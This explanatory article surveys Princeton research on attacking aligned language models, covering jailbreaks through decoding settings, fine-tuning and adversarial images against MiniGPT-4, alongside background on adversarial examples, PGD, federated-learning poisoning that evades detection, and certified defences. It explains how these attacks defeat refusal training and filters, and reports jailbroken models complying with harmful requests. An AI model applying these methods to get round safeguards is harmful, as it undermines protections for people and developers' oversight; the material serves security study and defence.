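# Princeton's attacks on aligned language models, its refusal benchmark, and its case for joining AI safety and security

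## The researchers, and how a model learns to refuse

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and the companies that build them train them to decline harmful requests. From 2023 on, researchers at Princeton University showed that fairly simple attacks can defeat this training. One team computed a single image that, when placed before a written request, led a model to carry out many requests it would otherwise have declined. Another team got open models to comply by changing their text-generation settings. Members of both teams then built SORRY-Bench, a test of which unsafe requests models decline, and argued that people who manage AI risks have to plan for attackers as well as accidents.

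### From probabilities to words

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A separate rule then picks one. The process repeats with that token added to the text, until the rule picks a special token that ends the reply.

Decoding is the rule for picking each token. The simplest version always takes the most probable token, so the same input should give the same reply every time. Most chatbots instead pick tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, which makes replies more varied. The temperature, top-k and top-p settings adjust this random choice.

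An invented case shows what each of them does. Suppose that a user asks for something that the model's developers trained it to decline, and that only four words can begin the reply: "Sorry", with a probability of 70%, "Unfortunately" with 15%, "Sure" with 10% and "Here" with 5%. (A real vocabulary holds tens of thousands of tokens, most of them with probabilities close to zero.)

Temperature, written T, changes how far apart the probabilities are. In effect, the program raises each one to the power 1/T and divides it by the sum of the results, so that the new values add up to 100%. At T = 1 nothing changes. At T = 0.5 the power is 2, and the squares of the four probabilities are 0.49, 0.0225, 0.01 and 0.0025, which add up to 0.525, so "Sorry" rises to 0.49/0.525, or 93.3%. At T = 2 the power is one half, which brings the probabilities closer together, and "Sorry" drops to 47.4%. As T approaches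 0, all the probability moves to the most probable token, which gives the same result as the earlier rule of always taking that token.

Top-k and top-p both exclude the least probable tokens. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens, so k = 2 leaves only the two apologetic openings. Top-p, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of the most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.9, the first two tokens reach only 85%, so "Sure" is also kept, which brings the total to 95%, and "Here" is excluded. In both methods, the program then rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 100%.

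| First word of the reply | T = 1, no cut-off | T = 0.5 | T = 2 | top-k = 2 | top-p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" | 70.0% | 93.3% | 47.4% | 82.4% | 73.7% |
| "Unfortunately" | 15.0% | 4.3% | 22.0% | 17.6% | 15.8% |
| "Sure" | 10.0% | 1.9% | 17.9% | 0% | 10.5% |
| "Here" | 5.0% | 0.5% | 12.7% | 0% | 0% |
| "Sure" or "Here" | 15.0% | 2.4% | 30.6% | 0% | 10.5% |

The bottom row shows the chance that the reply starts as if to comply. It ranges from zero to almost a third, and the model is the same in every column.

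Researchers must choose these settings whenever they measure how often a model refuses, and they choose differently. Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, drew ten replies to each request at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, set both to 0 to reduce randomness. A refusal rate measured with both at 0 may not hold at a higher temperature.

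### Teaching a model to refuse

The probabilities come from training. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large amount of text, much of it from the web. A model that predicts text well will not necessarily follow instructions, tell the truth or avoid doing harm, so developers add a second stage, alignment training, to make these behaviors more likely. In 2023 the two usual methods were instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback.

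In instruction tuning, developers collect pairs of an instruction and the answer they want, then adjust the model's weights (the numbers inside it that determine its output) to make those answers more probable. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the instruction and the tokens before it. Training lowers the negative logarithm of that product, which is a sum with one term for each token. In the invented case above, the first word of an answer that begins with "Sorry" contributes −ln 0.70, about 0.36. Once training has raised that word's probability to 99%, the term falls to 0.01. If enough of the pairs match a harmful request with a refusal, the model tends to refuse similar requests that were not among the pairs. Most models now answer a request for a racist tweet, an example from *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024),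 with only an apology.

In training from human feedback, people compare several replies to the same request and mark the best one. Developers train a second model, the preference model, to predict those judgements, and then adjust the language model to produce replies that the preference model scores highly. When raters prefer a refusal to a harmful answer, the language model becomes more likely to refuse such requests. Raters also favour helpful answers, and the two aims conflict, since a model that refused everything would be harmless and useless. Some newer methods drop the preference model and train on the comparisons directly. Xie and colleagues call both kinds of method preference optimisation.

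Results from the image paper suggest how much the method of alignment may matter. Its main test system was built on Vicuna, an open model that picked up ChatGPT's habit of declining because it was tuned on ChatGPT conversations. Another was built on Llama 2 Chat, which Meta had aligned with both methods, using human feedback on the results of deliberate attempts to provoke bad answers. Qi and colleagues gave each system 1,225 text openings that tend to draw out toxic continuations. Without any attack, 34.8% of the Vicuna system's outputs showed at least one toxic attribute, against 9.2% for the Llama 2 system. The two systems differ in more than their alignment, so human feedback may not explain the whole difference. The test also counts toxic text, which is a looser measure than compliance with a harmful request.

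Further training can also take refusal away. Qi and colleagues removed the guardrails of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20. They found that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data also weakened refusals, though less.

Refusal is easy to dislodge partly because training mainly affects the start of the reply. O'Regan (2025), in *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots, and how to fix them*, a Princeton news article, reports this explanation from Prateek Mittal, Peter Henderson, Xiangyu Qi and others from the same research. A reply that starts with an apology will normally go on to refuse, so training that fixes the first few tokens seems to fix the whole reply while leaving the later tokens almost unchanged. An attack that gets the model past its opening words therefore meets little further resistance. This is why a draw of "Sure"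 in the table above matters far more than one word in a long answer normally would. Ashwinee Panda, a co-author, lists on his home page four ways users can remove a model's alignment: prompting, prefilling (writing the first words of the reply for the model), changing the sampling settings, and fine-tuning.

Besides aligning their models, companies run filters that check what goes into a model and what comes out, such as OpenAI's moderation service or Meta's Llama Guard. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, grant that alignment and filters both reduce accidental harm in ordinary use, but they find clear gaps when somebody sets out to defeat these measures.

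### Jailbreaks, and what an attacker can reach

The word "jailbreak" comes from phones, where it means using a flaw in a locked device to get round the maker's restrictions, for instance to install unauthorised software on an iPhone. Jailbreaking a language model means getting round its alignment so that it does what its developers trained it to refuse. Early jailbreaks were a kind of social engineering, in which people wrote prompts by hand that gave the model a role to play, drew attention away from the harmful part of the request, or set the aim of being helpful against the aim of being harmless.

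An attacker's options beyond clever wording depend on their access to the model. An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can compute a gradient, which gives how much a small change to each number in the input would raise or lower the probability of a chosen reply. Anyone who downloads an open model such as Llama 2 has this access. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and read the replies, like most users of a hosted chatbot. Some services fall in between. In 2023 OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo on their own data without giving them the weights, and a service may also let customers set the temperature.

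The image attack is mainly a white-box attack. The researchers used gradients to compute adversarial examples, which are inputs built to make a model fail, and also tested these images on other models. The attack through decoding settings needs no gradients. It requires control over how the model generates text, which anyone running an open model on their own machine has.

### Who did the work

The image attack came from Prateek Mittal's security group and first appeared in June 2023. Mittal is a professor of electrical and computer engineering who works on privacy, network security and attacks on machine learning, according to Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. His earlier research influenced the design of Tor, a network for anonymous browsing, and Let's Encrypt, which issues security certificates to websites. Xiangyu Qi, one of his doctoral students, shared first authorship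 with Kaixuan Huang, a student of Mengdi Wang's in the same department. Wang, Panda and Peter Henderson were also authors. Henderson, who holds a law degree, was finishing a doctorate in computer science at Stanford and was still there when the fine-tuning paper followed in October. He joined Princeton in January 2024, with posts in computer science and in the School of Public and International Affairs.

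Computer scientists Yangsibo Huang, Samyak Gupta, Mengzhou Xia, Kai Li and Danqi Chen published the decoding attack as *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation*. Chen co-leads Princeton's natural language processing group, and Xia was her doctoral student. Huang wrote her doctorate under Li and Sanjeev Arora. She had earlier published a study with Gupta, Li and Arora of attacks that try to reconstruct private training data from the updates that participants share when they train a model together. So both teams had worked on attacks before they turned to chatbots.

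By 2024 the two groups were writing papers together. The paper on safety and security has 25 authors, including Yangsibo Huang, Chen, Wang, Henderson and Mittal. Li joined Chen, Henderson and Mittal on SORRY-Bench, whose four lead authors were Tinghao Xie and Qi from Mittal's group, Yangsibo Huang from computer science, and Yi Zeng of Virginia Tech. Calling this work Princeton's is a slight simplification, since Zeng and his Virginia Tech colleague Ruoxi Jia worked on both papers and on the earlier fine-tuning study.

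Several of the younger authors have since joined companies that build language models. Qi works at OpenAI on making the models robust, according to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Xia is also at OpenAI and has an assistant professorship waiting for her at Carnegie Mellon University, according to Chen's list of former students. Yangsibo Huang is a research scientist at Google in New York. Panda took a postdoctoral position at the University of Maryland. Of the senior authors, Mittal and Henderson are still at Princeton, and Princeton Engineering lists Henderson as an assistant professor. Chen is an associate professor there and spent the 2025–26 academic year on the technical staff of Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company.

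## Fooling image classifiers, 2017 to 2022

Before turning to chatbots, Mittal's group studied image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. A road-sign classifier, for example, outputs a probability for each of 43 kinds of sign, and the most probable kind is its answer. The classifier reads each pixel of a colour picture as three numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue.

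By 2017, other researchers had shown that an attacker could fool an accurate classifier by computing slight changes to these numbers that left the picture looking the same to a person. The altered picture is called an adversarial example.

Without a limit on the changes, the attacker could simply replace a stop sign with a speed limit sign. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the most that any of the numbers may change. At ε = 16/255, each number can move up or down by as much as 16, about 6% of the full range. The budget is a rough stand-in for "looks the same to a person", and it makes sense only when it is small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point out that once ε exceeds half the range, an attacker can turn every picture into the same flat grey. An earlier paper's figure of 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7 therefore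 showed only that its test attack was weak.

Small changes can fool a classifier because an image contains so many numbers. A 224-by-224-pixel color image has 150,528. Changing one by 16 has almost no effect, but an attacker can change each one in the direction that pushes the classifier toward a wrong answer, and the effects add up.

### The min-max objective and projected gradient descent

Ordinary training adjusts a classifier's weights, θ, to make its loss small on average. The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how wrong the classifier is on a picture x whose correct label is y. Usually it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to y, much as in instruction tuning. Mądry and colleagues put an attacker into the formula:

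min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of all changes δ that stay within the budget. The attacker solves the maximum inside the brackets by finding the allowed change that raises the loss most. The developer solves the minimum outside by choosing weights that keep even that loss low. If the developer could bring the whole expression to zero, no allowed change would fool the classifier.

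For a large network nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly in reasonable time, so attackers search for it. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, starts from a random point within the budget and takes small steps. At each step the program computes the gradient of the loss, keeps only the sign of each entry and moves each number by a fixed amount α in that direction. Then it pulls back any number that has left the allowed range, and this is the projection, written Π:

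x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α · sign(∇x L(θ, x(t), y)) ]

(The method climbs the loss here. The name comes from treating this as a descent on the negative loss.)

In an invented example, a pixel's red value is 120, the budget is 16/255 and each step is 4/255. The value can range from 104 to 136, and the random start puts it at 127.

| Step | Sign of the gradient | Value after the step | Value after projection |
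|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | 131 | 131 |
| 2 | + | 135 | 135 |
| 3 | + | 139 | 136 |
| 4 | − | 132 | 132 |
| 5 | + | 136 | 136 |

The sign can flip, as at step 4, because the slope for one number depends on all the others in the picture, which are changing too. A value that started at 250 would also reach the maximum of 255. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one particular wrong answer, so they use the loss for that label and step against the gradient, which makes the label more probable.

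In adversarial training, the developer runs PGD on the training pictures and trains the network on the results. Mądry and colleagues did this for CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, with ε = 8/255 and seven steps. Their network classified 87.3% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 95.2% for a network with ordinary training. On attacked pictures, its accuracy was 56.1% when the attacker took a single large step, 50.0% with seven PGD steps and 45.8% with twenty. Networks trained only on single-step examples with large ε had no resistance to PGD.

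The team also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures and always ended at similar losses. They conjectured from this that no attack using gradients alone would do much better, though they acknowledged that isolated points with higher loss could exist.

Such training has drawbacks besides lower accuracy on ordinary pictures. Princeton University's 2019 article *Protecting smart machines from smart attacks* reports a finding by Liwei Song, one of Mittal's students, that defences of this kind rely heavily on individual training examples. This makes it easier for an outsider to work out whether a given person's data was among them.

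### Road signs seen from a moving car

PGD as described alters a digital file, but a printed road sign must keep fooling the classifier as the light, distance and angle change. In *DARTS*, Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues (2018) therefore chose each change to minimise the average loss over a batch of randomly brightened, tilted and resized copies of the picture. They also set a minimum size for the change, because very small changes disappear in printing and filming.

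Some of the team's signs began as real traffic signs. Others began as company logos, or as blank discs on which the program filled in a shape or some lettering. A classifier built for traffic signs labels any picture as a traffic sign, so the team could alter a logo to make the classifier read it as, say, a stop sign.

They printed the results as 30-inch posters, fixed them to a pole two metres up, and drove towards them at about 16 kilometres an hour with a camera behind the windscreen. They measured success as the share of frames with a detected sign in which the classifier gave the label they had chosen. The success rate was 92.8% for altered traffic signs, 96.5% for custom signs and 52.5% for logos. The test was small and favoured the attacker. It covered two signs of each kind, picked because they had done well in simulation, and the altered traffic signs only had to make the classifier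 mistake one speed limit for another.

The team then tried the same pictures on a second classifier with a different design, to measure how well the attacks transferred. In digital form, only 7.1% of the altered traffic signs, 14.3% of the logos and 3.3% of the custom signs worked. But on the drive-by videos, the best altered traffic sign fooled the second classifier in 96.7% of frames, and the best custom sign in 97.7%. The low averages understate the danger, because an attacker needs only one sign that works. But both classifiers had learned from the same data, which probably made transfer easier.

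Adversarial training cut the digital success rate of attacks using altered traffic signs from 54.3% to 2.5%, and of those using logos from 85.7% to 11.4%. Logos remained more effective, perhaps because the training had used only traffic signs. A final design avoided this defence by using lenticular printing, the ridged plastic of novelty postcards, to show one sign at the driver's eye level and another at the height of the camera. The camera records an ordinary sign of the wrong kind, so there is no adversarial pattern for a defence to resist.

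These attacks targeted one component of a car, which may also have radar and other sensors whose readings conflict with a false sign. In the Princeton podcast *How artificial intelligence can be turned against us*, Nathans asked Mittal whether such attacks were already happening. Mittal knew of no real accident, though researchers at the security company McAfee had made a car with autopilot features read a 35-mile-an-hour sign as 85.

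### Attacks that need only the classifier's answers

Computing a gradient takes the weights, which most companies keep private. An attacker who can send pictures and read the scores can estimate it instead, by nudging one number at a time. *Output Randomization* (2021) gives the formula for number i, where f is the classifier, h is a small amount and e_i picks out that number:

g_i = [ L(f(x + h·e_i)) − L(f(x − h·e_i)) ] / 2h

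If h is 0.01 and the two losses are 2.32 and 2.30, the estimate is 0.02/0.02, or 1.

Estimating a gradient this way takes many queries. A common ImageNet classifier takes pictures of 299 by 299 pixels, which makes 268,203 numbers. At two queries per number, *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) gives a total of 536,406 queries for one gradient. A one-sided version that reuses the loss of the original picture needs 268,204, according to *Prior Convictions* (2018). Since PGD needs a new gradient at every step, ten steps by the two-sided method would take more than five million queries.

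Arjun Bhagoji, then a doctoral student of Mittal's, worked on this with Warren He, Bo Li and Dawn Song. They reduced the number of queries by estimating the gradient along far fewer directions than there are pixels, and they attacked a content moderation model that the company Clarifai sold as a service. In *Research Statement*, Bhagoji describes this as the first demonstration of adversarial examples against a deployed system. This is disputable, since *DARTS*, which he co-wrote, credits other teams with using transfer to attack real-world models. Later methods did not use gradients at all. *SoK* (2023), a review of black-box attacks, finds that these methods tend to work better under a fixed budget, while gradient estimation is better at finding the smallest change that succeeds. With either approach, keeping the weights secret slows an attack but does not rule it out.

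### Poisoning a model during training

In federated learning, many phones or companies train a shared model without pooling their data. Each participant trains a copy on its own data and sends back only the changes to the weights, and a server averages these changes. The server cannot inspect the data, so it cannot check whether a participant trained honestly.

Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, gave one of ten participants the hidden goal of making the shared model label a particular sandal as a sneaker while otherwise working normally. Averaging divides each participant's update by ten, so the malicious participant multiplied its update by ten before sending it. After three rounds the shared model was giving the wrong label with high confidence, and it still reached good accuracy on other pictures. Mislabelling the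 attacker's own data did not work, because averaging cancelled the effect even when that data included 1,000 copies of the sandal marked as a sneaker.

A server could detect the crude version of the attack because the malicious update performed badly on ordinary pictures and was statistically unusual. The team therefore had the attacker also train on ordinary data and keep its update close to the average of the others' updates from the previous round. By alternating between optimizing for the hidden goal and optimizing to avoid detection, the attacker passed both checks in almost every round.

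Two published rules for combining updates were supposed to withstand malicious participants. Krum adopts the single update closest to its neighbours, and the coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each weight. Krum picked the malicious update in 26 of 40 rounds, and with the median the model gave the false label a confidence near 0.9 in 11 of 14 rounds. Both rules were designed to stop attackers who want to wreck the model. This attacker wanted a good model with one error in it, and so could send updates that looked normal. The experiments were modest, using small greyscale pictures of clothing, census records and, in most tests, a single misclassified example. The weakness remained in 2024, when *Partner in Crime* reported a way to strengthen targeted poisoning that works against Krum, the median and FLAME, a newer defence.

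### Defences that come with a proof

A patch attacker is limited to a small area of the picture instead of by ε, and can change that area as much as they like, for instance with a sticker. Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020) found in *PatchGuard* that with a patch covering 3% of the pixels, ResNet-50, a standard classifier, misclassified 99.9% of their ImageNet test pictures.

They traced this to two features of the classifier's design. It gathers evidence from many positions in the picture, but each piece of evidence draws on up to 483 by 483 pixels, so a small patch can affect most of them. The classifier then averages the evidence, which lets a few extreme values dominate the result. PatchGuard restricts each piece of evidence to a small area, 17 by 17 pixels in its best ImageNet version, and discards the region whose evidence for a class is suspiciously strong. This leaves the attacker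 with patches too weak to change much, because the defence removes strong ones. For a patch covering 2% of the pixels, the team could prove that the answer would stay correct on 26.0% of ImageNet pictures, whatever the patch showed and wherever it was. Accuracy on unaltered pictures was 54.6%, against 76.1% for ResNet-50 without the defence.

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) removed most of that loss by altering the picture and leaving the classifier unchanged. The defence covers part of the picture with a mask, classifies the rest, and repeats this with a set of masks chosen so that at least one hides the whole patch wherever it lies. If all the answers agree, it outputs that answer. If they differ, it takes each minority answer, keeps the mask that produced it and adds a second mask, trying each one in the set. If a minority answer stays the same with every second mask,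 the defence outputs it. Otherwise, it outputs the majority answer.

If the classifier labels a clean picture correctly under every possible pair of masks, that picture is certified against any patch of the assumed size, even from an attacker who knows the whole defence. After an attack, one of the masks hides the whole patch. The classifier gives the right label under that mask, and still does when any second mask is added. A wrong label can come only from a mask that leaves some of the patch showing. Adding the second mask that hides the patch brings back the correct label, so the defence rejects the wrong one.

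On ImageNet, PatchCleanser reached 83.9% accuracy on unaltered pictures and 62.1% certified accuracy against a patch covering 2% of the picture. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) still calls it the best certified patch defence for classifiers that give one label per picture. The developer has to estimate the patch size in advance, and larger patches need larger masks, which hide more of the picture.

### Why other defences kept failing

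Most published defences had no proof of robustness. Their designers ran existing attacks, saw them fail and reported a robust classifier. Then somebody designed an attack for that particular defence and broke it. Xiang and colleagues describe this happening to two early patch defences, one that looked for the patch and erased it and one that smoothed suspicious areas. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner had broken ten methods for detecting adversarial examples in the same way.

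Many of these defences had made adversarial examples harder to find without removing them. For example, a defence might round every pixel value before classification. Tiny changes to the image then no longer affect the output, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD can't use it to find an adversarial example. The attacker can instead compute the gradient as if there were no rounding, estimate it from larger changes, or use an adversarial image computed on another model. An attack designed around a known defence is called an adaptive attack.

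The min-max formula shows why a failed attack is weak evidence of robustness. An attack finds one value for the inner maximum, but the true maximum may be higher. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper limit on a classifier's real robustness, and a better attack can only lower it, as happened when Mądry and colleagues went from one step to twenty. A certificate gives a lower limit. Researchers concluded that they should test a defence against the strongest attacker its threat model allows, one who knows how the defence works, and report the worst result. Qi, Huang and colleagues later applied the same distinction between average and worst cases to AI policy.

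RobustBench, a public leaderboard that Francesco Croce, Vikash Sehwag, Mittal and others started in 2020, standardised the testing. It runs the same four attacks on every classifier at the same budget, usually 8/255 for CIFAR-10. One of the four uses only the classifier's outputs, so it still works when a defence makes the gradients useless. Because the attacks are not adapted to each defence, the organisers restricted entries that rely on randomness or on missing gradients, and lowered a classifier's score when someone found a stronger attack.

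In 2019, Bhagoji, Daniel Cullina and Mittal asked how well any classifier could do against an attacker who alters pictures. Suppose there are two classes with 100 pictures each. If the attacker can turn a picture from each class into the same third picture, the classifier must give that third picture one label, so it will be wrong for one of the two. If the largest set of such pairs that uses no picture twice has 12 pairs, every classifier makes at least 12 errors in 200, or 6%.

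Optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the least cost, extends this to any distributions. Moving a picture of one class onto a picture of the other costs 0 if the attacker can make them identical and 1 if not. If the lowest average cost is C, the lowest possible error is (1 − C)/2. In the example C is 0.88, which again gives 6%. Some classifier always reaches this limit, so the formula cannot be improved. In later work on the same question, Bhagoji reports that the training methods then in use fell far short of what was achievable. Part of that gap may be unavoidable, since the limit for a finite set of pictures allows for a classifier that has memorised them.

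### What carried over to language models

The gradient attack needed little change to work on language models. A targeted attack on a classifier raises the probability of a chosen label. For a language model, the attacker instead chooses how the reply should begin and minimizes the sum of the negative log probabilities of those tokens. The 2023 image attack on chatbots did this by running PGD on a picture. Text is harder to attack than images because a token cannot be shifted by 4/255, so the attacker has to swap it for another. Transfer remained useful, since an attacker can compute an input on an open model and try it on a closed one. Researchers also continued to state what the attacker knows and can change, and to call for adaptive tests.

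Hiding the changes to an image mattered much less in jailbreaking chatbots. Altered road signs have to escape drivers' notice, but someone jailbreaking a chatbot usually supplies the picture themselves, so they have nobody to deceive and can alter it as much as they like.

Chatbots also lack the fixed list of classes that image classifiers have. PatchCleanser checks whether answers agree, which is simple with 1,000 possible labels. Two chatbot replies can carry out the same harmful request with hardly a word in common, so a defence that compares replies needs a definition of what counts as the same answer.

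Chatbot replies also have no single correct label, unlike pictures of stop signs, where a program can count a classifier's errors. A chatbot can refuse in countless ways, apologise and then help, or answer half the question, and people disagree about which requests it should refuse. A person or another model therefore has to judge each reply before anyone can calculate how often an attack succeeded.

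## Jailbreaking models with altered images, June 2023

By 2023 some language models accepted pictures as well as text. OpenAI and Google had announced such models, and researchers had built smaller open ones, including MiniGPT-4, the main model tested in the image attack.

A vision-language model of this kind joins an image encoder to a language model. The language model first converts each token of text into an embedding, a long list of numbers, and the image encoder converts a picture into embeddings of the same form. In MiniGPT-4, each picture becomes 32 embeddings, which take up the space of 32 text tokens in the input. Its language model is Vicuna with unchanged weights, so without a picture MiniGPT-4 is the same as Vicuna.

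Vicuna had learned from text conversations to refuse harmful requests. Qi and colleagues studied what an attacker could do to it by controlling the image it receives. Their attacker has the model's weights and places an image before a harmful request in a single exchange. The goal is one image that works for any such request, including requests not used to make it. This is more ambitious than fooling a classifier about one road sign, and more worrying, because anyone could download such an image and use it without knowing how to make another.

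### The objective

The team first collected 66 derogatory sentences, of which 21 were about one gender, 28 about one race and 17 about the human race. Qi and colleagues got them by prompting the first LLaMA model, which had no alignment training, and then removed the repetitive and harmless ones by hand. They searched for the picture that made these sentences most probable:

x_adv = argmin over x in B of Σ (i = 1 to 66) −log p(y_i | x)

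Here y_i is one of the sentences, p(y_i | x) is the probability that the model produces it after the picture x, and B is the set of pictures the attacker allows. The sum has the same form as the loss in instruction tuning, but the attacker adjusts the picture instead of the weights.

The formula contains no request, since the model receives only the picture during the search. The attacker adds a harmful request once the picture is finished, and that request may be unrelated to the 66 sentences.

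The team found the picture by running 5,000 steps of projected gradient descent, using eight of the sentences in each step. In the constrained version, they started from a photograph of a panda and changed each pixel value by at most 16/255, 32/255 or 64/255. In the unconstrained version, they started from random noise and let the pixels take any value.

Qi and colleagues compare their attack to prompt tuning to explain why a picture that encourages insults also makes a model explain how to commit a crime. In prompt tuning, a developer adapts a model to a new task without changing its weights, by computing embeddings that make the right answers to a few examples more probable. These embeddings can work about as well as fine-tuning when placed before later inputs. The attack uses the same method for a harmful purpose. The 66 sentences are examples of how a jailbroken model talks, and the model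 generalises from them as it would from examples of an ordinary task.

The same group's fine-tuning study, in which ten harmful examples removed the guardrails of GPT-3.5 Turbo, fits this account, but the image experiments do not test it directly. The team could have repeated the search with 66 harmless sentences, or with sentences on a single subject, to see how much the examples mattered. The picture may also work partly by making the model less likely to open with an apology.

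### Why pictures are easier to optimise than text

The gradient accurately predicts how a small change to a pixel will affect the loss. Swapping a token is a large change, so the gradient gives only a rough, often wrong estimate of each possible replacement's effect. The program therefore has to run the model on the most promising candidates to see which one helps.

Qi and colleagues count the possible inputs to show how much more freedom images allow than text. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, each of which can take 256 values, which gives about 10^362,507 possible pictures. Text that takes up the same 32 places in the model's input, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, allows 10,000^32, or 10^128, combinations. With the smallest budget for altering the picture, 16/255, most numbers can still take 33 values, which allows roughly 10^228,000 pictures.

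These figures somewhat exaggerate the advantage. The encoder reduces every picture to 32 embeddings, so many different pictures must give the language model nearly the same input. A larger space is also not necessarily easier to search. The gradient matters more, since it gives the attacker a useful direction at every step.

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, found it fairly trivial to attack a model by adjusting its input embeddings directly. This is of little use against a public text-only chatbot, because the adjusted embeddings don't correspond to real words that a user could type. A chatbot that accepts images removes part of this obstacle, since its users can influence 32 or more embeddings through the image encoder.

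### Results on MiniGPT-4

Qi and colleagues wrote 40 harmful requests in four categories: attacks on groups of people, disinformation, violence and crime, and hostility to humanity as a whole, which they label "X-risk". They sampled ten replies to each request and judged by hand whether each reply contained the harmful content. The table gives the share that did. The last column, which pools all 400 replies, does not appear in the paper.

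| Input before the request | Identity attacks | Disinformation | Violence and crime | Hostility to humanity | All replies (computed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary picture | 26.2% | 48.9% | 50.1% | 20.0% | 40% |
| Altered picture, 16/255 | 61.5% | 58.9% | 80.0% | 50.0% | 67% |
| Altered picture, 32/255 | 70.0% | 74.4% | 87.3% | 73.3% | 78% |
| Altered picture, 64/255 | 77.7% | 84.4% | 81.3% | 53.3% | 79% |
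| Altered picture, no limit | 78.5% | 91.1% | 84.0% | 63.3% | 82% |
| Adversarial text, 32 tokens | 58.5% | 68.9% | 24.0% | 26.7% | 46% |

Every altered picture jailbroke the model more often than the ordinary one in every category. The rate for identity attacks rose from 26.2% to as much as 78.5%, and the targets included religious minorities and disabled people, whom the 66 sentences did not mention. The sentences did not deal with disinformation or crime either, yet the rate for violence and crime rose from 50.1% to as much as 87.3%.

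The team also sampled 100 replies to each of two requests. When asked to write a hateful speech about humanity, the model refused 98% of the time with the ordinary picture and complied 83% of the time with the picture altered at 16/255. When asked for advice on getting away with murder, it refused 70% of the time with the ordinary picture and complied 78% of the time with the altered one.

MiniGPT-4's responses to the ordinary picture weaken these results. With that picture, the model already complied about half the time with requests for disinformation and for violence and crime, so in those categories the attack overcame refusals that were already unreliable. A model that refused nearly everything would have been a harder test.

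The sample is also small. Of the 24 percentages for single categories, 23 exactly fit a split of 13, 9, 15 and 3 requests, and the other is off by a tenth of a point. On that split, which the pooled column uses, the figures for hostility to humanity rest on three requests. The drop from 73.3% to 53.3% between the budgets of 32/255 and 64/255 is then from 22 replies to 16, out of 30, and a single request could account for all of it. Ten replies to one request show how reliably the model answers that request, but little about how it would answer a different one.

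The team ran a larger test with the 1,225 toxic-text openings from the RealToxicityPrompts collection. Two programs, Perspective API and Detoxify, scored each output on six attributes, and an output counted as toxic if any score passed 0.5. The first two columns of figures show the share of outputs with at least one toxic attribute, and the last two show Perspective's results for single attributes.

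| Input before the opening | Any attribute (Perspective) | Any attribute (Detoxify) | Identity attack | Sexually explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary picture | 34.8% | 29.1% | 2.7% | 12.2% |
| Altered picture, 16/255 | 53.6% | 46.4% | 8.4% | 14.1% |
| Altered picture, 32/255 | 59.4% | 51.3% | 14.6% | 14.9% |
| Altered picture, 64/255 | 67.2% | 61.4% | 15.9% | 16.9% |
| Altered picture, no limit | 66.0% | 61.0% | 17.4% | 14.6% |
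| Adversarial text, 32 tokens | 54.8% | 49.2% | 7.0% | 14.9% |

The toxic share of outputs nearly doubled, from 34.8% to 67.2%, and scores from both programs show the same pattern. Identity attacks became about six times as common, while sexually explicit outputs rose by less than half. So the subject of the 66 sentences influenced which kinds of toxic output increased most, though the picture's effect extended well beyond that subject.

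In both tables a larger budget sometimes did worse. The attacker optimises the picture for 66 sentences and then measures something else, so a picture that fits those sentences more closely may do less for an unrelated request. The best possible fit cannot get worse as the budget grows, because every picture within 32/255 of the panda is also within 64/255 of it, but 5,000 steps may not find the best picture.

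Chance probably explains some of the dips among the 40 requests, where the pooled rate rises at every step. It is less likely to explain the dip in a third test, in which Qi and colleagues gave 1,000 harmful prompts from an earlier collection to MiniGPT-4 and scored the replies with three automatic tools. All three flagged the most replies at 32/255. OpenAI's moderation service, for example, flagged 9.4% with the ordinary picture, 24.7% at 32/255 and 20.7% at 64/255. The team warns that such tools miss much harmful text, so these rates are probably too low.

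Qi and colleagues also ran the toxicity test on two other models, and the result for the one built on Llama 2 Chat partly answers the objection about weak refusals. That model's share of toxic output rose from only 9.2% to 52.3% with an image computed on it, though this too measures toxic text and not compliance. The researchers call their evaluation a proof of concept and acknowledge that no recognised standard exists for judging replies by hand.

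In July 2023 an adviser to a member of the European Parliament suggested that the EU's AI Act could standardise methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback. Qi and colleagues replied that such training on text does not protect a model against attacks that use images, and that each new kind of input needs its own defences. They wanted rules flexible enough to change as the best methods changed.

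### The same attack in text

To test whether pictures were the weak point, Qi and colleagues repeated the attack with text. They replaced the picture's 32 embeddings with those of 32 text tokens, which did not have to make sense, and minimised the same sum over the same 66 sentences for 5,000 steps. They searched with AutoPrompt, a 2020 method that picks one position in the text at a time, tests the most promising replacements there and keeps the best. The search took about 12 times as much computation as the picture attack and still ended with a higher loss than the 16/255 picture.

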